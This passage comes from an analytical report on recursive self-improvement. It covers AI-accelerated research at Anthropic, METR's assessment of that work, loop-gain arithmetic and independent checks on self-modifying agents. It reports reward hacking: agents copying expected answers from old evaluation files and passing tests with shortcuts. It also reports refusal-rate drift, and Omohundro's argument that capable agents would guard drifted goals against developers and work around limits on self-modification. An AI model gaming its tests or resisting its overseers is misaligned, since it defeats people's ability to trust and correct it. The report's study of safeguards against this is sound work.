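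The first half of the dichotomy is the arithmetic of capped scores again, because quality in the proof is a score between 0 and 1. It applies even to an agent whose ability grows exponentially. Suppose ability is the odds of solving a task, and it doubles every round:

| Round | Ability (odds of success) | Score | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50.0% | – |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 66.7% | 16.7 points |
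| 2 | 4 to 1 | 80.0% | 13.3 points |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 88.9% | 8.9 points |
| 4 | 16 to 1 | 94.1% | 5.2 points |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 97.0% | 2.9 points |

The score levels off while ability keeps doubling. Ord gives a similar example from chess, where a steady rise in Elo rating, the usual measure of playing strength, means an exponential rise in the odds of beating a given opponent. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues call the proof elementary and say the real difficulty is the assumption that quality has a fixed maximum.

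Their measurements have a related weakness. When Claude Sonnet revised its solutions to 55 programming tasks, the average gain fell from 0.156 in the first round of revision to 0.068 and then 0.029. But the program stopped working on a task once it was solved, so solved tasks added nothing to the later averages and the tasks that remained were harder.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose a better test but have not run it. Researchers would keep the model fixed and give it four scaffolds in turn: one without tools, one that can run tests, one that can also search code, and one that can write new tools and keep them. They would then count how many tasks the agent solves at least once in many attempts. If richer scaffolds let the agent solve new tasks, the set of possible changes can grow without a new model. If the count stays the same, these scaffolds only help the agent find the same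 solutions sooner.

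## How strong the loop is inside AI companies

The largest self-improvement loop now running is inside the AI companies, whose models write code, run experiments and help train their successors. SICA rewrote itself directly, but in a company an improvement passes through many people and several models before it helps build the next model, and people still choose the research directions. Each round produces new model weights, so this loop does not have the limit that a fixed model places on SICA and AIDE².

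### What the models do and what people still decide

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

The steepest rise is in experiments with a fixed goal. With each release, Anthropic asks the new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These gains depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so they do not carry over to real training runs.

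Claude agents have also run a whole research project on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

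Choosing the next step is harder to automate. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, showed models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

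Work that AI doesn't speed up limits the rest, a principle known as Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If three quarters of the work speeds up tenfold, the whole job gets done only 3.1 times as fast. Speeding up that part further can never make the whole job more than four times as fast, because the remaining quarter still takes as long as before. Anthropic has already met one such limit, because its engineers cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

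Estimates of AI's overall effect on researchers depend on the question asked. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean that an hour of work with AI, including meetings and thinking, is worth four hours without it, and considers that very unlikely. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from the eightfold rise in code that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. This inference assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion. In a broader survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast but at most doubling the value of the work.

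### METR's assessment of Anthropic

People can work much faster without producing better models much faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt so far to measure how fast the models are improving. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis.

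The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that unreleased models raised this figure, since an earlier estimate without the latest of them was about 1.7.

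The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. With other assumptions about how difficulty varies among the benchmark tasks, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those alternatives fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Most of the team settled on about twice the old pace for well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

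METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI mattered a lot in late 2025, but guesses that AI now accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the cause. One researcher described trying far more ideas now that each no longer took a day or two to implement, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Nearly all of AI's contribution comes from helping people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw "signs of life".

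Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information before publication, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up its competitors. Outsiders can redraw the graph of index scores but cannot check METR's reasons for attributing 80% of the acceleration to AI.

### The threshold of two

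Anthropic's safety policy also sets a threshold at a doubled pace, which it calls "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes two conditions for meeting it. Capabilities must be advancing, or about to advance, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The cause must also plausibly be AI's contribution to research, not growth in compute or other inputs.

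In August, Benzinga (2026) reported Anthropic's public position that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to Brinsa, the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2x, and METR calculated 1.97x from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra thinks it has already met.

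The evidence in the company's February risk report was weaker. In May, METR (2026) criticised the report for relying on a small staff survey and for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

### A doubled pace with a loop gain below 1

A loop can double the pace of progress without sustaining itself. Suppose people supply 10 units of progress every round, and each round's total adds q times its size to the next, where q is the loop gain. If q is below 1, the pace settles at 10 / (1 − q).

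| Round | Progress per round, loop gain 0.5 | Progress per round, loop gain 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 15 | 21 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 33.1 |
| 3 | 18.8 | 46.4 |
| 4 | 19.4 | 61.1 |
| 5 | 19.7 | 77.2 |

The pace in the first column approaches double and stays there, while the pace in the second passes double at once and keeps rising. A single measurement showing that the pace has doubled is consistent with either column.

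METR's figures suggest a loop gain well below 1 if the pace has settled. AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9 in the pace, or 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. That corresponds to a loop gain of 1 − 1/1.7, or 0.41, not far from the 0.56 that follows from the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues. But if the pace is still climbing, this calculation doesn't show where it will stop. A self-sustaining loop would appear on the index as a line that keeps getting steeper, and one year of scores from a few models is too little to distinguish a gentle curve from a straight line.

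Some critics see a one-time increase in the pace of progress in the data. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes that the rate of progress of OpenAI's models on the public index also roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, then stayed about constant. That change coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to explain it. Anthropic's doubling a year later could be the same one-time increase. The two doublings did not quadruple the industry's pace, because Anthropic caught up with OpenAI and then took the lead.

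METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers fits this reading. METR also accepts that something other than AI may have started the acceleration, but judges, from evidence nostalgebraist could not see, that AI is the main thing sustaining it. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redraws METR's graph and takes a position between METR's and nostalgebraist's. The scores fit a jump when the Mythos models appeared, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one.

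Computing power complicates the attribution further. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but research also needs compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more of it. In the model Tadepalli uses,

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

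If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the effect on a logarithmic scale. Applying that share to METR's 80% would attribute 44% of the acceleration to AI labour, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half. The feedback is then also slower than it looks, because part of it depends on budgets and chip deliveries.

OpenAI has published nothing as detailed as METR's assessment. Its coding models' share of research compute has grown a hundredfold, but this measures how much OpenAI uses them, not how much faster its models improve.

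### From a doubled pace to forecasts for 2027

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates how much help researchers must be getting from AI if the pace of progress has doubled. Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments, and if the two matter equally, effective labour must rise by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the required increase in labour may now be about 10 times.

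A tenfold gain in this sense is like giving every researcher ten days for each calendar day. Anthropic's staff reported a similar speed-up, twelvefold, in October, but that number comes from informal emoji polls on Slack, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

If better models speed researchers up further, the gains could compound, and Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. By the same arithmetic, if algorithms normally supply between half and two thirds of progress, they must improve 5.5 to 7 times as fast to quadruple the overall pace. That takes 30 to 49 times the original labour, even before allowing for ideas that get harder to find. The extrapolation therefore depends on AI quickly multiplying research labour several times over again, with no shortage of compute for experiments. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that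 METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts within days of METR's assessment. In August, even under its most aggressive model, there was less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by 1.7 times by November 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

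| What the forecast extends or fits | Expected date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Staff's own estimates of their speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's record of how far it has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| AI's research judgement, at the recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
| The group's full model, fitted to a 1.7-fold pace in November 2026 | February 2027 |

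These methods are less independent than they look, because all of them rely on METR's estimate or on data from Anthropic. The full model's forecast also depends on how the speedup from AI reached 1.7 times. When Lifland and colleagues added the condition that the speedup was only 1.2 times in May, the forecast moved later. By the calculation above, going from 1.2 to 1.7 means the loop gain rose from 0.17 to 0.41 in six months. The feedback would then be strengthening quickly but still too weak to sustain itself, and a forecast of runaway growth would depend on the gain continuing to rise.

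### Tasks with a clear answer

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR considers the link to wider ability uncertain. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable results and on open-ended ones. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that superintelligence would follow. They expect the speed at which AI's effects arrive to depend more on changes in people and organisations than on the abilities of models.

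How much this weakens the loop depends on what drives progress in AI. Anthropic argues that major new ideas are years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, work that Claude does well. Even if Claude never learned to choose good directions, each researcher could direct much more work. But a company that can run ten times as many experiments gains little if it picks the wrong ones. In Anthropic's test, Claude rarely improved on a researcher's choice when that choice was good.

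Salvaggio objects to the word "self" in "recursive self-improvement". The objection fits AI companies well, since the thing improving is the whole company, including its staff, chips, revenue and models. But runaway growth can still happen with people in the loop.

### Attempts to slow the loop

A developer can also weaken runaway growth by lengthening the generation time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

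The delay probably doesn't postpone dangerous capabilities by much. In December, the AI Futures Project estimated a median postponement of two to three days. One likely reason is that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so the training run can start in January with six more weeks of algorithmic improvements.

The 14-day wait is short compared with current rounds. About five months passed between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, so two more weeks would have lengthened that round by roughly 9%. If rounds shrank to a month, the same wait would lengthen them by almost half. The wait would also cap the number of rounds at 26 a year, which rules out the ever-shorter rounds that Ord's vertical asymptote requires. But the cap applies only to Anthropic, and its previous models can keep doing research during the wait.

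## Whether accepted mistakes feed growth or choke it

A self-modifying agent accepts good and bad changes by the same rule, so runaway growth and runaway error can affect each other. An illustrative model helps show how, though nobody has fitted it to a real agent.

Suppose a share h of the changes that an agent accepts is false, meaning that they raised the proxy score without improving the agent. Each true change adds r to the agent's ability, and each false one costs d, both in per cent. On average,

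net gain per accepted change = (1 − h) × r − h × d

The agent improves only while h, the false share of accepted changes, is below r / (r + d). If r and d are both 2%, that limit is 50%. The agent then gains an average of 0.94% per accepted change when h is 26.4%, and loses an average of 0.31% when h is 57.8%.

These two shares come from steps 10 and 100 of the kernel runs in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, where the agents were not modifying themselves and the figures were shares of tasks, not of accepted changes. If a self-modifying agent accepted one change per step and its false share rose steadily between the same values, its ability would rise about 37% from step 10 to a peak at about step 78, then fall about 3% by step 100.

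In this model, ability grows exponentially if r and h stay constant and h is below the limit, and it grows faster still if better agents also find larger improvements. If mistakes reduce ability, runaway error ends runaway growth by raising h past the limit, where ability starts to decline, unless the gains increase quickly enough to compensate. If r had doubled to 4% by the time h reached 57.8%, the agent would still gain 0.53% per change. More harmful mistakes stop growth at a lower h. If r is 2% and each mistake reduces ability by 18%, growth stops when h is only 10%.

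The proxy score may not reveal when growth turns into decline. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses a similar problem in reinforcement learning, where a program called a verifier accepts or rejects a model's answers. The reward depends on the total share of accepted answers, regardless of how many are correct and how many are hacks. This invented example has the two properties that the paper describes:

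| Stage of training | Correct answers | Accepted hacks | Reward | Hacks as a share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| Middle | 50% | 25% | 75% | 33% |
| Late | 42% | 48% | 90% | 53% |

Up to the middle stage, the model gets more answers right even though hacks make up a growing share of what the verifier accepts. After that, the reward keeps rising while correctness falls.

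### What a second check adds

Suppose a second, independent check catches half of the false changes and passes all of the true ones. Of every 100 changes that the first test accepted, 57.8 were false and 42.2 were true. The second check leaves 28.9 false changes and all 42.2 true ones, so the false share falls from 57.8% to about 41%, and the net gain returns to +0.37% per accepted change. The table starts with 50 changes that passed the first test.

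| False share after the first test | Second check | Changes kept | Final false share | Total effect on ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26.4% | No | 50 | 26.4% | +60% |
| 26.4% | Yes | 43 | 15.2% | +82% |
| 57.8% | No | 50 | 57.8% | −14% |
| 57.8% | Yes | 36 | 40.7% | +14% |

A real check would also reject some good changes. If it catches a share c of the false changes and wrongly rejects a share f of the true ones, it helps as long as

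h × c × d > (1 − h) × f × r

When c is one half and r equals d, a loop with a false share of 57.8% can lose up to 68% of its good changes to a check before the check does more harm than good. At a false share of 26.4%, the limit is 18%, so a check that rejects too many good changes can do net harm early in a run.

Some checks barely reduce agents' ability. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), making the test environment harder to exploit cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. The agents' success rate went from 83.2% to 82.8%, a difference well within chance.

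*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes PROCTOR, a working loop with several layers of checks. It rewrites the instructions of agents that mostly review contracts. One language model diagnoses failures and another drafts a change. Ordinary code checks the draft, and then a third model, called the Teacher, approves or rejects it. After approval, a coordinating agent applies the change, reruns the tests and restores the old instructions if the pass rate has fallen.

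In about 50 rounds, the fixed rules blocked or reversed a change or result 13 times. In six of these cases, the Teacher had approved a change that then lowered the pass rate, once from 88.9% to 33.3%. If a typical good change adds 2 points, that mistake would have cancelled the gains from about 28 such changes.

When mistakes reduce an agent's ability, they also slow its growth, so independent checking both limits runaway error and speeds up growth. Developers who want a better agent will welcome the faster growth, but for anyone who fears runaway growth, it is a drawback of a standard safety measure.

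### Mistakes that cost no ability

The brake works only if d is above zero. If false changes don't reduce ability, the net gain is (1 − h) × r, which stays positive however many of them the agent accepts. Drift in safety traits, such as SE-Agent's falling refusal rate, can leave ability intact, and nothing in a loop that selects for ability corrects it.

Growth and drift can then happen together. Suppose each accepted change adds 0.94% to an agent's ability and lowers its refusal rate for harmful requests by 0.7 points. After 25 changes, the agent is 26% more able and its refusal rate is 17.5 points lower. If greater ability also lets the agent complete each round faster, its refusal rate falls faster per month, even though each change still lowers it by the same amount.

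Some drift eventually makes an agent less capable. An agent that increasingly reports success without running its tests may still do as well on easy tasks, then break its own code when it attempts a difficult edit. Drift can help, as in AIDE², but a developer who doesn't measure a trait cannot know which way it is changing.

### Would a capable agent protect its goals?

According to one argument, sufficiently capable agents would prevent harmful drift themselves. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) identifies tendencies that advanced AI systems of any design will have unless explicitly counteracted, including tendencies to improve themselves and to represent their goals clearly as utility functions.

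*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a talk on the paper, extends this argument to protecting those goals. A better algorithm helps a system for the rest of its existence, but a subtle change to its goals could make it work against its present goals for just as long. The system would therefore study itself carefully before changing anything. For instance, an agent that loves books would guard against a change that made it want to burn them.

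Omohundro allows three exceptions. A system might rewrite its stored utility function to satisfy a goal about that function's contents. It might delete parts of a very large utility function to save memory. Or it might give itself a desire for revenge and reveal this to its rivals, because a credible threat of retaliation deters attacks.

The argument assumes that an agent predicts how a change will affect its goals and judges the change by its current goals. Everitt and colleagues arrived at this condition when they formalised the argument. Existing acceptance rules include neither step. Under SICA's formula, for example, a change that makes the agent less honest can still be selected.

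Being nearly rational may not be enough either. Tětek and colleagues show that the possible damage from small errors in choosing actions grows faster the more heavily an agent discounts the future. If the error is 1% of the maximum value, total loss is possible as early as step 45 with a discount factor of 0.9, and as early as step 8 with 0.5. A rule that considers only the next test result resembles an agent with an even lower discount factor.

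The bound also limits only the average loss. An agent that can earn at most 10 and tolerates an expected loss of 0.1 could accept a change that makes it lose 9 in a situation with a 1% chance of occurring, because the expected loss is only 0.09. Safety traits often matter in such rare situations.

More capable agents may come closer to the careful reasoning that Omohundro describes. But they would protect whatever goals they had by then, even from their developers and even if those goals had already drifted. Omohundro expects such systems to treat barriers to self-modification as problems to solve, perhaps by building a separate agent to do what they cannot. Developers therefore cannot leave the checking to the agent, and they have reason to set up an outside check before the agent can get around it.

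### What an independent check needs

A check is of little use if the agent can find the answers. In early runs of Wahi's system, agents opened files from previous evaluations and copied the expected answers, scoring 47 out of 47 on a set of contract tests. Without access to files, agents with the same instructions scored 68.1%.

A faulty test exposed the copying. Its answer key listed an ordinary full stop in a contract's preamble as a fatal violation, which no honest analysis would conclude. Wahi now deliberately adds impossible tests like this one and calls them canary cases. An agent that passes one has probably seen the answers. An agent that cheats more selectively could fail the canary on purpose, though Wahi has not observed this.

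Restricting access also helps. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, stronger boundaries around the evaluation reduced exploits by 41.5% on their own, and limiting access to files reduced them by 36.9%.

Hidden tests can still share a weakness with visible ones. *EvilGenie* (2025), another benchmark for reward hacking, includes three cases in which Claude Code, running on Sonnet 4, passed both sets of tests with a shortcut that did not solve the problem in general. The test cases for that problem were poorly distributed, so neither set exposed the shortcut.

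Wrong answer keys cause similar trouble. A data error in Wahi's system labeled contracts without required tax clauses as acceptable. When the agent correctly reported the missing clauses, the loop counted this as a mistake and deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions. The deletion would have passed more tests with the same wrong labels.

Several similar models don't provide much independence. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues had 30 agents from one model family attempt 55 programming tasks. The average agent failed 35.6% of them. If the agents had failed independently and every task had been equally hard, there would have been only about four tasks that at least half of them failed. There were 23, and on some tasks all 30 failed. These agents wrote code rather than judging it, but judges from one family may also overlook the same errors.

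In the model above, a second check reduced the false share from 57.8% to 41%. A third check with the same blind spots would leave it at 41%, while one that independently caught half of the remaining false changes would reduce it to about 25%.

To catch drift, developers also have to measure the traits they care about, such as refusing harmful requests and reporting failures honestly. They should compare each new version with the original agent as well as the incumbent. If the rule allows each round to lower the refusal rate by up to 2 percentage points relative to the incumbent, the rate can fall by 50 points in 25 rounds without breaking the rule. A limit on the total drop from the original agent would prevent this.

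These traits are hard to test reliably with few cases. Most of Wahi's test sets had only four to eight held-out cases, so a single case changed the score by 12 to 25 points. On the largest set, one run raised the score by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers this good evidence of a general improvement, but the held-out gain corresponds to only two cases.

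A safety test that helps determine which changes are kept also becomes a target for optimization. PROCTOR limits this by hiding the held-out cases and the details of any failures from the models that propose and review changes. It uses the held-out pass rate only as a warning sign. But the drafting model retains the Teacher's objections for up to three attempts, so it may learn to satisfy the Teacher instead of improving the instructions.

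Finally, the result has to arrive before later rounds build on the change. A full round of PROCTOR on the largest test set took 14 minutes. If the loop kept running during a day-long human review, the reviewed version would be about 100 rounds old by the time the review finished. Pausing the loop for each review would avoid this but slow growth to one round per day.

Testing also accounts for most of the cost. In that run, the models used about 15,000 tokens (words or word fragments) to diagnose, draft and review the change, and about 45 million to run the tests. A developer under pressure to save money or time will therefore be tempted to cut the tests first.

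### Undoing a change

When a check finds a problem late, developers can restore an earlier version if they kept it, but they need to know when the problem began. With 64 saved versions, they can find the first faulty one in six tests by repeatedly testing the middle version and discarding the half that cannot contain the first fault, as long as the fault is easy to detect and persists once it appears. A gradual decline has no single starting point, so developers have to decide in advance how much change they will accept.

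Going back to an earlier version discards all the good changes made since then. If each accepted change improves an agent by 0.94%, ten changes improve it by almost 10%, and 100 changes by about 156%. The longer a mistake goes unnoticed, the more tempting it is to repair the latest version instead of restoring a clean one. Repair is risky if the mistake has damaged the tools or judgement that the agent would use to make it.

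A rollback must also cover everything that carries information between rounds. PROCTOR makes this easier by keeping lasting changes in two readable records, the agent's instructions and a scorecard. It also restarts the three advisory models each round. If an agent also keeps its own memory, restoring only its code could leave the lesson that caused the problem in that memory. No rollback can recall an email the agent has sent or remove its code from another company's product.

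### When to require stronger safeguards

Governments and companies have not agreed on when self-modification needs closer supervision. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit organisation, launched the *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* with an initial grant of $875,000. The research programme aims to set practical risk thresholds and establish how developers should monitor systems that modify their own behaviour and when they should escalate a concern. *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* (Jackson, 2026) examines how to distinguish true recursive self-improvement from routine AI development, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards.

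Retraining is an inadequate trigger for new safety assessments. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues point out that current safety frameworks schedule these assessments around training, so a scaffold that an agent rewrites between training runs may go unexamined. SE-Agent, for example, became less safe without any retraining.

The experiments on self-modifying agents suggest other criteria for how closely to supervise an agent. It needs closer supervision if it can edit its judge or the records that the judge reads, if its changes carry over into many later tasks, or if it completes rounds faster than anyone can check them. An agent that rewrites its notes for a single task and then discards them is less risky, because its mistakes have less chance to build up.

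Developers could also set a threshold for the false share itself, estimating it by thoroughly testing a random sample of accepted changes on new tasks. With 100 changes, the standard error is at most 5 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a false share of 26% from 58%, but not 45% from 50%. However, testing small changes thoroughly takes a lot of resources, and an audit of ability would miss changes that affect only safety.
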